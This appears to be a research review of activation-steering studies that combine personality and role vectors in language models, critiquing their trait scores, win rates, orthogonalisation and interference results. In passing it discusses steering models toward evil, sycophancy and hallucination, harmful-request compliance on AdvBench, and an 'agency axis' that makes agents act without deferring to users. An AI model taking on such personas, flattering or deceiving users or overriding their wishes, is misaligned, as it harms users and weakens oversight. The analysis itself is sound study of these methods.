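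In a follow-up experiment on the first pair, the researchers held the outgoing coefficient at 1 and varied the compassionate coefficient from −1 to 2, with three runs at each of five neighbouring layers. At layer 20, the agreeableness score rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion stayed between 84.2 and 86.1. The compassionate vector did not shift extraversion by more than 1.2 points at any layer.

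However, the same experiment suggests that the vectors do interfere, which the paper doesn't discuss. Subtracting the compassionate vector on its own lowered compassion by 19 points, from 90.8 to 71.8. With the outgoing vector present, the same subtraction lowered it by less than 6 points, from 91.0 to 85.3. The paper gives the same scoring method for both experiments, so the outgoing vector seems to have blocked about 70 per cent of the suppression. Perhaps the judge rates sociable replies as warm regardless of their other content. Either way, addition predicted the result well when the experimenters raised compassion but badly when they lowered it, which matters for anyone who wants to remove one trait from a persona while keeping the others.

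### An inventive and nervous model

The best worked example of addition in *PERSONA* combines the inventive and nervous vectors, each with a coefficient of 1. The researchers also scored carelessness, because its vector overlaps with the nervous one. The table's predictions add the separate effects of the two vectors to the unsteered score. For nervousness, the prediction is 13.0 − 0.2 + 32.6 = 45.4.

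| Steering | Inventive score | Nervous score | Careless score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive vector | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous vector | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both, as addition predicts | 88.2 | 45.4 | 11.2 |
| Both, as measured | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

Both traits keep nearly all of their separate strength, and the unwanted carelessness equals the sum of their two small contributions. That exact match is partly luck. The paper reports the ten single-trait scores at a coefficient of 1 twice, and self-interest differs by 1.9 points between the two sets, so the method can't reliably measure agreement to a tenth of a point. The scores are still precise enough to show that neither trait overwhelmed the other.

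The pair was also an easy one to test. The researchers chose it because the inventive vector overlaps little with either of the others, and they report the result only for a coefficient of 1, where nervousness still scores below 50 and can rise much further. At a coefficient of 2, each trait scores above 96 on its own, so adding the vectors could barely have raised the scores. As with the earlier example of flattery and deceit, separate scores don't show how the two traits relate to each other.

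### Are the vectors "approximately orthogonal"?

*PERSONA* calls its personality vectors "approximately orthogonal", meaning close to perpendicular. That is hard to reconcile with the cosine similarity of 0.601 between nervous and careless, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. In a space of several thousand dimensions, two random directions would almost always have a similarity between −0.1 and 0.1. Other pairs of traits from different dimensions overlap even more, with similarities of 0.635 for outgoing and careless, −0.714 for calm and careless, and 0.751 for calm and dependable. The researchers attribute these overlaps, too, to associations in the training text, but that explanation doesn't make the vectors orthogonal. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* cites a separate 2026 study by Bhandari and colleagues that found Big Five steering directions to be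 geometrically dependent.

The behavioural evidence supports the claim better than the geometry does. Steering with the nervous vector alone at a coefficient of 2 raised nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, from 2.8 to 18.2. If the nervous and careless vectors are about equally long, this steering also moves the activations about 1.2 times as far in the careless direction as the careless vector does at a coefficient of 1, which produces a carelessness score of 83.8. The overlapping part of the nervous vector therefore seems to produce much less carelessness than its size would suggest, although the paper doesn't give the lengths needed to confirm this. It would be fairer to say that the vectors are often far from perpendicular but had mostly separate effects in the cases the researchers measured.

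The ten poles form 40 pairs, excluding the five pairs of opposites. The paper describes trait scores for only two of them, outgoing with compassionate and inventive with nervous. Neither is among the strongly overlapping pairs it highlights. No experiment added nervous to careless or calm to dependable, or measured how much carelessness the outgoing vector adds, despite the larger overlap. The method in *Controllable and Explainable Personality Sliders for LLMs at Inference Time* doesn't assume that vectors are compatible. It relearns each further trait's direction on activations that the earlier vectors have already shifted.

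Even success on all 40 pairs would only be evidence about combinations that nobody had extracted jointly. The combinations themselves may not be new to Qwen, since its training text surely includes many anxious inventors, for example.

Trait scores also don't show whether a combined persona will comply with harmful requests. The researchers tested each vector on AdvBench, a set of such requests, and counted how often the model complied. The rate was 25.3 per cent without steering, 29.8 per cent with the inventive vector and 21.1 per cent with the nervous one. Adding the two vectors' effects predicts a rate of 25.6 per cent for a model steered with both, almost the same as without steering. The researchers recommend testing combined vectors for safety before using them but report no such test, so it isn't known whether compliance rates add up as neatly as trait scores.

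### Choosing the mixture turn by turn

The most ambitious part of *PERSONA* lets the model choose its own mixture. Before each reply, it goes through these steps:

1. The model reads a description of its character and the current message, and proposes an adjustment between −2 and 2 for each of the five dimensions. The instructions suggest, for example, more extraversion for networking and less agreeableness for setting boundaries.
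2. The program drops every adjustment smaller than 0.5.
3. For each remaining dimension, it picks the vector for the high or low pole, rescales it to a standard length and multiplies it by the size of the adjustment.
4. It adds the results together and steers the whole reply with the sum.

In one example, a public defender called Elena has to turn down a team lunch because of a court deadline. The mixture raises dependability by 1, lowers outgoingness by 1 and lowers compassion by 0.5. The unsteered model declines with warm thanks, while the steered model replies "Thanks, but I'll pass this time" and then mentions urgent case files. The three-trait combination has roughly the intended effect, but this is a single reply, and a prompt asking for a firm refusal might have produced the same one.

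The extra step adds only about 0.6 seconds to a reply that takes 11. The researchers wrote 100 characters, with eight situations for each, and had GPT-4.1-mini choose between the steered and unsteered replies. Overall, it chose the steered reply in 73.2 per cent of cases for Ministral-8B and 90.8 per cent for Qwen3-4B, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of "up to 91%". Four other models fell between these two. On depth and insight, however, it chose the unsteered replies slightly more often for both Ministral-8B and Qwen3-4B.

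These win rates have a serious flaw. The judge's prompt, as printed in the paper, labels the replies "Steered" and "Non-steered" and puts the steered reply first. If the judge favours the first option, or interprets "steered" as "better adapted to the character", every win rate would be inflated. The comparison also gives the steered model an advantage unrelated to the vectors, because only the steered condition includes a step that identifies which traits the situation calls for. A fairer control would describe the same five adjustments in the unsteered model's prompt.

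Comparisons between versions of the method are more trustworthy, since any bias from the labels should affect them all alike. Restricting the adjustments to −1, 0 or 1 lowered the win rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 83.4 to 75.2 per cent, so the strength of the vectors does seem to matter, even if the absolute win rates are too high.

The other headline result is that steering nearly matched fine-tuning on PersonalityBench, averaging 9.60 against 9.61. The benchmark adds the scores for two opposite poles, for a maximum of 10. It steers towards one pole at a time, so the result shows that single vectors can compete with fine-tuning, but not that traits add. Although the averages are close, steering did better on neuroticism (9.79 against 9.42) and fine-tuning did better on extraversion (9.86 against 9.45). Prompts with model-written trait descriptions averaged 9.43, so the benchmark barely separates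 the better methods.

### Blending whole roles

Pai and colleagues wanted to make a single model as creative as a group of models that discuss a problem in different roles. They extracted vectors for roles such as creative professional, environmentalist and futurist from three models: Gemma-3-4B-it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The standard recipe takes its negative examples from an opposite character, but they took theirs from a plain helpful assistant. This makes sense because an environmentalist, for example, has no obvious opposite that would be useful here. As a result, every role vector probably contains part of the general difference between playing a role and answering plainly.

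They then averaged the vectors and steered at layer 20 with a coefficient of 2. With two roles, averaging halves each vector, so each has an effective coefficient of 1.

To see which roles came through in Llama, they asked for neutral plans, such as a redesign of the hospital experience, and had three judge models divide 100 points among five characteristics. If the roles simply added, and half the dose had half the effect, the blend would score midway between the two single-role results. It didn't come close:

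| Steering | Creative | Environmental | Analytical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 14.9 | 35.7 |
| Creative professional | 43.2 | 13.5 | 13.2 |
| Environmentalist | 19.2 | 30.8 | 23.1 |
| Both, as addition predicts | 31.2 | 22.2 | 18.2 |
| Both, as measured | 43.9 | 12.3 | 13.8 |

The blend uses half the creative dose, yet it is almost indistinguishable from the creative professional alone. It is also slightly less environmental than the unsteered model. Pai and colleagues conclude that the method works "not as a simple summation of traits".

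The scoring probably explains only part of this. Since the points must total 100, a rise in one characteristic forces others down, and a reply with a great deal of both would score the same as one with a moderate amount of both. But the creative vector alone left the environmental share at 13.5, and adding the environmentalist vector should not have reduced it further. Given the uneven steps in the Big Five table, the two vectors may also need different coefficients. If the creative vector reaches its full effect at a coefficient of 1 and the environmentalist vector needs 2, halving both would keep the creative role and lose the environmentalist one.

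Pai and colleagues instead prefer the explanation that the environmentalist supplies the ideas, the creative professional supplies the style, and the judges notice the style more easily. In their hospital example, the model proposed "Community Gardens" under the environmentalist vector and "Fractal Forests", gardens growing inside glass domes, under the blend. The full replies they print support this explanation less well. The environmentalist's plan includes renewable energy, waste reduction and cycling paths, none of which appears in the blended reply. The reply from the creative vector alone mentions recycled wood and sustainable ecosystems, so on this question the blend looks less environmental than the creative professional alone. Part of the blend's safety plan reads "Gravity-defying gravitational waves cradle fragile forms", which is not a usable idea.

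The blend would have looked successful from the activations alone. Pai and colleagues measured how far it shifted the activations along each role's direction, and the shift was positive for both roles. This was nearly guaranteed at layer 20, where they had just added both vectors, but the shift persisted in later layers. The environmentalist role was therefore still present in the model's activations, even though it was hard to find in the replies.

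#### Creativity scores

The blend did well on creativity questions, the task that motivated it. Pai and colleagues used four sets of these questions, such as finding unusual uses for a mug, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers for originality from 1 to 5. Their main blend combined the creative professional, the environmentalist and the futurist, with the futurist counted twice to match a four-member discussion group. They compared it with the plain model, the plain model with more random word choice, a prompt naming several roles, and a discussion among four copies of the model.

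| Task | Qwen, best rival | Qwen, blend | Llama, best rival | Llama, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 4.24 | 4.71 | 4.21 | 4.38 |
| Listing examples | 3.49 | 4.57 | 3.46 | 4.53 |
| Scientific problems | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.70 | 4.48 |
| Finding similarities | 3.19 | 4.36 | 3.33 | 4.39 |

Gemma scored between 4.79 and 4.97 without steering, so it had hardly any room to improve. Eleven volunteers also rated a small sample and gave the blend the highest average originality on all four tasks. On the unusual uses task, however, the blend led the discussion by only 3.67 to 3.55, and individual ratings varied by more than a point.

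A high originality score is not good evidence that the roles combined, because the creative professional role may have produced it alone. Pai and colleagues report that every blend containing that role was highly creative. Their test of different coefficients is also puzzling. In Llama at layer 20, raising the coefficient from 0.1 to 2.0 increased originality only from 4.47 to 4.53, yet the unsteered model never scored above 3.73 on any of the four tasks. Either a very small coefficient produces nearly all of the improvement, or something other than the vector differs between the steered and unsteered runs. A run with the coefficient set to zero in the same test would show which, but the paper doesn't report one.

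The researchers also varied the number of vectors from one to seven. Originality improved as they went from the creative professional alone to a blend of three roles, then levelled off, which they take as a sign that the benefit isn't simply additive. But because the method averages the vectors, each added role weakens the others. In the blend of seven, the creative professional has an effective coefficient of about 0.29, compared with 2 when used alone. This dilution could explain the levelling-off, which is therefore weak evidence about how many roles a model can combine.

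## Steering all 171 pairs of 19 traits

*PERSONA* and *BILLY* tested only a few hand-picked combinations. Zeng and colleagues steered with all 171 pairs of the 19 generic traits in their audit, so their result doesn't depend on a choice of easy pairs. Both traits came through in 64 pairs. In another 67, one trait came through and the other faded, and in the other 40 both lost much of their strength.

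The researchers steered Qwen3-8B by adding both vectors at layer 20, each with a coefficient of 2.5, the highest they used in their tests of single traits. They used one layer for all pairs because most traits responded best at about the same depth, and layer 20 was most often the best. The judge was gpt-oss-20b, so it wasn't grading its own replies in this experiment.

### Constructive, dominant and destructive pairs

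Zeng and colleagues compare each trait's score in the pair with its maximum score when steered alone. They then give the pair one of three labels:

- It is constructive if both traits score at least 50 in the pair and neither has lost more than 20 points.
- It is dominant if one trait scores at least 50 and the other has lost more than 20 points.
- It is destructive if both traits have lost more than 20 points.

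Suppose charisma scores 85 and impoliteness scores 90 when steered alone. The label then depends on their scores in the pair:

| Charisma | Impoliteness | Points lost | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 72 | 10 and 18 | constructive |
| 75 | 60 | 10 and 30 | dominant |
| 40 | 35 | 45 and 55 | destructive |
| 60 | 60 | 25 and 30 | dominant or destructive |

The rules overlap, as the last row shows, and they also leave a gap. In *PERSONA*'s inventive and nervous pair, both traits kept almost all the strength they had separately, but nervousness reached only 44.8, so none of the three labels fits. *PERSONA* labels all 171 pairs without explaining how it classified such cases. A pair can also count as "constructive" even if both traits lose 20 points, so the label is a weaker claim than addition.

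### Results by type of pair

Three of the 19 traits are natural in Qwen3-8B, meaning the model shows them without steering, and the other 16 are steerable. The combined score in the table is the sum of the two trait scores, averaged over the pairs in each row.

| Type of pair | Pairs | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Combined score (out of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 171.53 |
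| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 | 118.93 |
| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 | 71.02 |

No pair that included a natural trait was destructive. But evil, sycophancy and hallucination are all steerable traits, so a persona built from them relies on pairs in the last row, where only 29 per cent kept both traits.

Even that figure may be too high, because the published averages are hard to reconcile with the published rules. The 64 constructive pairs have an average combined score of 106.11. Without the three natural pairs, the other 61 average about 102.9. A constructive pair must score at least 50 on both traits, for a combined score of at least 100, so nearly all of these 61 pairs would have to score almost exactly 100.

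The mixed pairs make this result stranger. If each of the 35 constructive steerable pairs scored only 100, the 26 constructive mixed pairs could average at most about 107. The 22 dominant mixed pairs would then have to average at least 133 for all the mixed pairs to average 118.93. Mixed pairs in which one trait faded would therefore have a much higher average combined score than those in which both survived.

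That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the researchers labelled some pairs constructive because neither trait had lost much, even though one or both scored below 50. This would also explain how the pairs in the gap got a label. If so, some of the 35 steerable pairs labelled constructive never clearly showed both traits.

### Evil, sycophancy and hallucination

The paper's appendix lists evil with sycophancy, evil with sarcasm, and anger with evil as examples of destructive pairs, but gives no scores for them. It names no pair that includes hallucination, although the researchers tested all 18. Fifteen of those combine hallucination with another steerable trait, so they could have had any of the three outcomes. The other three combine it with a natural trait, so they were not destructive.

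The failure to combine evil with sycophancy matters because a flatterer with bad intentions is a familiar kind of manipulator. Zeng and colleagues define evil as pursuing harmful, deceptive or malicious outcomes, and sycophancy as agreeing with the user regardless of the evidence. One reply can do both, for instance by praising a user's plan to stop taking a necessary medicine, so a conflict between the definitions doesn't explain why the pair collapsed.

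The questions might be partly responsible. One of the evil questions asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, so the model has no opinion to agree with. A typical sycophancy question asks whether the model agrees that social media has made society shallower, which gives it little opportunity for malice. The paper doesn't specify which questions were used for the pairs. If the model answered only one trait's questions when steered with a pair, the other trait could score lower for that reason alone.

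Zeng and colleagues describe the destructive pairs as mostly aggressive or stylistically clashing. Yet anger and evil hardly clash, and the vectors in destructive pairs were the most alike on average. Their mean cosine similarity was 0.24, compared with 0.13 for constructive pairs and −0.02 for dominant pairs. The differences are small, and Zeng and colleagues rightly warn that similarity alone doesn't predict the outcome. Still, these averages count against the idea that destructive pairs fail because their vectors point in opposite directions and cancel.

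The definition may also make strong vectors look destructive. A trait that scores 90 when steered alone can easily lose more than 20 points, but one that scores 15 can't. Anger and sycophancy are among the traits with the largest gains at their best layer, so they can lose many points. Anger, impoliteness and sarcasm all appear in many destructive pairs.

### Do natural traits act as anchors?

Zeng and colleagues take their results as evidence that natural traits act as anchors. On this view, training has made these traits defaults, so they persist when the model is steered with another trait's vector, and at most they suppress the trait they are paired with. The paper cites a related finding about resistance to drift from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which identified a direction that separates a model's default assistant character from other roles. Keeping activations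 within a normal range along that direction reduced harmful or bizarre replies. But Lu and colleagues also conclude that training after pretraining "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant character, so the defaults may not be very firm anchors.

The survival of the natural traits can be explained without an anchor. Loquacity, for example, means long and detailed replies, which Qwen3-8B writes even without steering. If an anger vector makes the model write a long, angry reply, that reply will score high for loquacity even without the loquacity vector. A score that barely depends on steering is unlikely to fall by more than 20 points unless the other vector suppresses the trait, and if the natural trait doesn't fall that far, the pair can't count as destructive. Many of the 26 constructive mixed pairs could therefore amount to steering with one vector while the judge also scores something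 the model does by default.

The default also can't explain why a natural trait suppresses its partner, because the default is already present when the researchers steer the partner alone. If anger scores 85 alone and 50 alongside the agreeableness vector, the difference is the agreeableness vector, which may point partly away from anger. If the two vectors had equal length and a similarity of −0.4, adding the agreeableness vector would cancel 40 per cent of the push towards anger. The low average similarity of dominant pairs fits this explanation, although that average also includes the 45 dominant pairs in which both traits are steerable.

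The evidence also comes from only three natural traits, which seem from the paper's examples to be agreeableness, conscientiousness and loquacity. The 48 mixed pairs combine these three with the same 16 partners, so they are not 48 independent tests. Luck is still an unlikely explanation. If every other trait appeared in at least one destructive pair, three traits chosen at random would have only a 1 in 969 chance of avoiding all the destructive pairs. Besides being natural, the three traits all suit a thorough and helpful reply, and none is hostile or theatrical. The experiment can't show which of these shared properties protects them.

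Testing a second model, gpt-oss-20b, would help here because it has seven natural generic traits, which would form 21 natural pairs instead of three. One of these traits is humour, which fell even when the model was steered with the humour vector. If humour also collapsed in pairs, being a default would not be enough to make a trait an anchor.

### Two full-strength vectors push harder than one

The experiment changes two things at once: it adds a second trait and it pushes the model further from its normal activations. For two vectors of equal length with the same coefficient, the combined push has this length:

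combined length = single length × √(2 + 2 × cosine similarity)

At the average similarity of the destructive pairs, the sum of the two vectors is about 1.57 times as long as one vector. Adding it changes the model's activations as much as a single vector with a coefficient of 3.9 would, well outside the audit's range of 0 to 2.5. Trait scores also fell at high coefficients in the sweep by Bas and Novak, so some pairs may have failed because the total push was too strong. The labels can't be used to identify these pairs because they are based only on trait scores. A gibberish reply would score low on both traits and count as destructive interference, and the paper reports no coherence scores for the pairs.

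But the size of the push can't be the whole explanation, because by the same formula the push in the constructive pairs was nearly as large, at about 1.50 times the length of one vector. Actual vectors differ in length, so the difference may be greater than these averages suggest, but the paper doesn't report the lengths for each pair.

*Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (Chia, Wong and Pan, 2026) also suggests that 2.5 is a high coefficient for joint steering. Chia, Wong and Pan report that steering individual traits at 2.0 already made their models incoherent. When they combined up to eight traits, they used coefficients between 1.0 and 1.5, with 1.0 for Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the same family as Qwen3-8B. They used different traits and filtered the vectors first, so the right coefficient for Qwen3-8B could differ.

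In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) provide the best evidence on whether weaker steering solves the problem. They tested 36 writing styles, such as a formal tone or the use of similes, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each style, they searched for the layer and coefficient that gave the highest trait score while keeping coherence at 75 or above. When they steered with two styles at once, the average trait score fell by 16 to 40 points however they combined the vectors, and one style often dominated the other.

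Three of their methods show the effect of strength and layer:

| Method | Qwen: points lost | Qwen: coherence | Llama: points lost | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each vector at its own layer, full strength | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Equal lengths, both at layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |
| Equal lengths, both at layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |

In the last two methods, each vector has roughly the strength of an average trait vector with a coefficient of 1. This weaker steering made the text much more coherent, but the traits still lost at least 20 points. Excessive strength therefore seems to explain the incoherence better than it explains the weak traits. However, the loss is measured against each trait steered alone, apparently at its own best coefficient, so some of it may come from the lower coefficient rather than from interference between the traits.

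The results also cast doubt on the popular remedy of applying vectors at separate layers. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) cites one earlier finding that applying several vectors at the same layer can be destructive and another that using separate layers works better. In the experiments by Subbiah and colleagues, however, separate layers at full strength gave the least coherent text of the three methods in both models. A possible reason, described in *Controllable and Explainable Personality Sliders for LLMs at Inference Time*, is that the first vector shifts the activations that reach later layers, while the second vector was fitted to activations without that shift.

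Adding more traits made the results worse. When Subbiah and colleagues combined four styles, most of the methods produced no net expression of them in summaries and emails. A persona such as the charming, patient and cruel manipulator needs at least three traits, so success with pairs would not guarantee that steering could produce it.

### Missing controls and a sweep at lower coefficients

The audit had no random-vector controls, so it is unclear why the 40 destructive pairs were destructive. In the pair of evil and sycophancy, for example, evil may have collapsed because of something specific to sycophancy, or because almost any second vector of that length would have disrupted it.

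*Angular Steering* (2025) includes a similar control for refusal. Its method rotates activations within a plane defined by two directions, and one test paired the refusal direction with a random one. Most of the models became noticeably harder to steer, although Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct remained easy to steer. When both directions were random, five of the six models showed little or no effect. A random partner can therefore weaken a useful direction even if random directions do little by themselves. Rotation differs from addition, and refusal isn't a character trait, so these results only show that the control is worth running.

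The audit also has only one result per pair, with no estimate of how much it would vary between runs. Zeng and colleagues don't report how the pair labels would change with different thresholds. A pair in which each trait loses 19 points gets a different label from one in which each loses 21, although the results are nearly the same.

Testing the 40 destructive pairs at lower coefficients would show whether they fail because the steering is too strong or because the traits interfere with each other. The researchers already have scores for each trait alone at coefficients of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Running the pairs at those four settings would take 160 runs, slightly fewer than the original 171. If evil and sycophancy each scored about as high together at a coefficient of 1 as they do alone, the collapse at 2.5 would be due to excessive strength, and the two traits could form a persona at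 a lower setting. If sycophancy lost a large share of its gain whenever evil was present, even at the lowest coefficients that produce a clear effect, the traits would be interfering with each other. The share matters more than the number of points because a weakly steered trait has few points to lose. Replacing the evil vector with a random one of the same length would then show whether the interference came from evil in particular.

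The useful test for the mixed pairs is to keep the steerable trait's coefficient at 2.5 while lowering the natural trait's coefficient to zero. If the natural trait's score stays high throughout, the trait did not need its vector. If the steerable trait recovers as the other coefficient falls, the natural trait's vector was suppressing it, not the model's default disposition.

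## Making trait vectors independent: orthogonalisation and its limits

If traits interfere because their vectors overlap, researchers could remove the overlap by making the vectors perpendicular before adding them, which is called orthogonalisation. It is easy to do, but in the most thorough test so far it removed little of the interference in the models' behaviour.

### What overlap does to a sum

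If two trait vectors have length 1 and cosine similarity c, their sum pushes the activations 1 + c along each trait's direction, because each vector contributes 1 along its own direction and c along the other. This push is what matters for a trait, rather than the sum's total length, √(2 + 2c). For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6, and their sum, (1.6, 0.8), pushes 1.6 along both directions.

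The last two columns below show the values needed for a push of exactly 1 along each trait. Each vector needs a coefficient of 1/(1 + c).

| Cosine similarity | Length of the sum | Push along each trait | Coefficient for a push of 1 | Length of that sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.79 | 1.6 | 0.625 | 1.12 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| −0.6 | 0.89 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.24 |

Adding two trait vectors that overlap overshoots on both traits, while adding two opposed vectors partly cancels them. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports a cosine similarity of 0.682 between extraversion and openness, and −0.554 between agreeableness and neuroticism. With vectors of equal length, adding the first pair would move activations 1.68 times as far along each trait as that trait's vector alone, and adding the second pair only 0.45 times as far.

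### The composition and negation theorems

In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) formalise this geometry in two theorems. They mainly aim to measure a model's personality from its activations instead of its questionnaire answers, and the theorems help justify treating traits as directions.

The composition theorem concerns two vectors that each raise their own trait's score close to the maximum. The experimenter adds one at full strength and the other with an adjustable coefficient.

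- If the similarity is zero or positive, both traits can score near their maximum, provided the adjustable coefficient is at least about 1 − c. At a similarity of 0.6, a coefficient of 0.4 is enough, because the first vector already supplies the other 0.6.
- If the similarity is negative, no coefficient works. At −0.6, a coefficient of 1 gives each trait a push of only 0.4. Raising it to 1.6 gives the second trait its full push but leaves the first with 0.04.

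The negation theorem concerns removing one trait while keeping the other. A sufficiently negative coefficient does this when the vectors are perpendicular, and a range of negative coefficients also works when they are opposed, as expected, because the first vector already pushes against the second trait.

Adding more of an aligned vector should strengthen the second trait, yet Ma and colleagues interpret the result for mildly aligned traits as showing that a small positive coefficient can weaken it. Their inequality guarantees only that the second trait stays short of full expression. In the simple geometry, removing an aligned trait also weakens the first trait. At a similarity of 0.6, cancelling the push along the second trait takes a coefficient of −0.6, which cuts the push along the first from 1 to 0.64.

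The trade-off for opposed traits is also less absolute than it sounds, because the theorem fixes the first coefficient at 1. If the experimenter can raise both coefficients to 2.5, each trait gets its full push even at a similarity of −0.6. The combined push is then 2.24 times as long as a single vector, which strains the theorem's first assumption, local linearity. Under this assumption, a trait's score rises in proportion to the push along its direction, with an error that may grow with the square of the push, so the longer push allows an error five times as large. Opposed traits therefore force a trade-off to the extent that strong steering takes the model out of the range where scores respond linearly, and the coefficient sweeps suggest that it often does.

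A second assumption is that fine-tuning a model on a persona shifts its activations mainly along that persona's own direction. The first assumption matters more here because it nearly rules out interference between perpendicular vectors before any test. If a trait's score depends only on the push along its own direction, a perpendicular vector can affect it only through the error. The 40 destructive pairs, whose vectors had a positive similarity on average, already fit the theory badly.

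### Perpendicular vectors with the same side effects

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested whether perpendicular vectors have separate effects. They extracted Big Five vectors from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct (which they call Mistral-8B), using text labelled high or low for each trait. They steered the models with one vector at a time, before and after removing the overlap between vectors, and measured all five traits.

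Two of their methods are the most informative:

- Soft projection acts only on pairs with a similarity beyond 0.5 in either direction, and subtracts half of the overlapping part. In LLaMA, the largest similarity left was 0.527.
- Hard orthonormalisation adjusts all five vectors together until every pair is perpendicular and every vector has length 1. The remaining similarity in LLaMA was below one in a hundred million.

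The models answered interview questions based on a Big Five questionnaire, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5. The effect of a vector is the rating with the vector added minus the rating with it subtracted, so it can't exceed 4. For each vector, Bhandari and colleagues compare the effect on its own trait with the largest effect on any other. Averaged over the five traits, their figures are:

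| Overlap removed | LLaMA: own trait | LLaMA: largest side effect | Mistral: own trait | Mistral: largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 3.08 | 2.40 | 2.62 |
| Soft | 2.96 | 2.86 | 2.54 | 2.50 |
| Hard | 3.14 | 2.86 | 2.34 | 2.24 |

Removing all the overlap reduced the largest side effect by only 7 per cent in LLaMA and 15 per cent in Mistral. The perpendicular openness vector in LLaMA still changed three other traits about as much as it changed openness. It raised openness by 2.9 points, extraversion by 3.0 and agreeableness by 2.7, and lowered neuroticism by 3.0.

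The vectors kept nearly all of their strength on average. The main exception was neuroticism in Mistral, where the effect fell from 0.7 to 0.1, but that vector had hardly worked to begin with. By contrast, strict orthogonality led to a substantial drop in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, an earlier paper from the same group. That experiment instead projected out the shared part, which can remove much more of a vector.

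Bhandari and colleagues found that orthogonalisation reduced fluency. For openness in LLaMA, the fluency score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when the vector was added, and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when it was subtracted. They conclude that the part the trait vectors share helps the model write fluently.

But fluency fell about as much under soft projection, which casts doubt on this explanation. Soft projection kept between 85 and 100 per cent of each vector, so if removing overlap reduced fluency, the drop should have been smaller. Some of the drop may also reflect differences between experiments, because the fluency scores for unmodified vectors come from the group's earlier paper.

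### Why the side effects survive

Hard orthonormalisation makes the new vectors perpendicular to one another, but not to the original ones. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.6 are about 53 degrees apart, and the method turns each outwards by about 18 degrees. The first new vector still has a similarity of 0.32 with the second original vector. If the model's behaviour depends on the original directions, about half of the unwanted push towards the other trait remains.

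Removing the side effects completely would mean subtracting from each vector its whole overlap with the other. Neither new vector would then push along the other's original direction, but their similarity to each other would be −0.6. Being perpendicular is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for vectors to be free of side effects.

A comparison within the study supports this. Bhandari and colleagues also tried Gram–Schmidt, a greedy method that goes through the vectors in order and removes each one's overlap with those before it. Its vectors are as perpendicular as those from hard orthonormalisation, yet in LLaMA the 20 side effects averaged 1.61 points in size, compared with 2.18 for the hard method. The gap was smaller in Mistral, at 1.60 compared with 1.75.

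The researchers reject the greedy method because it damaged the meaning of the vectors. In LLaMA, the conscientiousness vector lowered conscientiousness by 3.0 points. They blame the order of the steps, but removing overlap can't reverse a vector, whatever the order. A more likely cause is the software, since standard routines for this calculation can return a vector with its sign flipped, which would be trivial to correct.

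The measurement method may also exaggerate the side effects. In the published tables, the results for openness steering are all multiples of a tenth and those for extraversion steering are multiples of an eighth, which matches the ten openness items and eight extraversion items in the standard 44-item questionnaire. The judge therefore seems to have rated all five traits using only answers to the steered trait's questions. An answer about artistic interests contains little evidence of anxiety, so the judge may have inferred neuroticism from a generally cheerful or gloomy tone.

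Bhandari and colleagues attribute the coupling to correlations between traits in the training data, and *PERSONA* explains the overlap between its nervous and careless vectors in a similar way. If the model's later layers have learned the same correlations, steering towards one trait may bring out the others even when the vectors are perpendicular.

### Five traits and one agency axis

Vectors can also have similar effects when they hardly overlap in the first place. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) found this in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. Yap looked for five traits that matter when a model carries out tasks: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration (willingness to take risks) and deference.

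Yap trained sparse autoencoders to find the trait vectors, instead of using the difference in means. These networks break activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each trait, he fitted a linear predictor to these features and converted it back into a vector in the residual stream. He then gave the model 50 tasks in which it could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help.

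The table gives the effect of each vector at a coefficient of 2. Effects are in Cohen's d, which here is the difference between the averages with and without steering, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.8 counts as large.

| Vector | Autonomy | Tool use | Persistence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
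| Risk calibration | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

Every vector affected some other trait at least as much as its own. The persistence and risk-calibration vectors moved autonomy by 1.29, but their own traits by only 0.52 and 0.40. The persistence vector also moved persistence in the wrong direction, and the deference vector made the model less deferential. Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly shift one "agency axis", the tendency to act independently instead of deferring to the user.

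This axis appears in behaviour but not as a shared direction in the activations. The highest similarity between any two vectors was 0.086, so orthogonalisation would remove almost nothing. Most of the vectors come from different layers, which makes their similarities hard to interpret, but the tool-use and risk-calibration vectors come from the same layer and have a similarity of −0.065.

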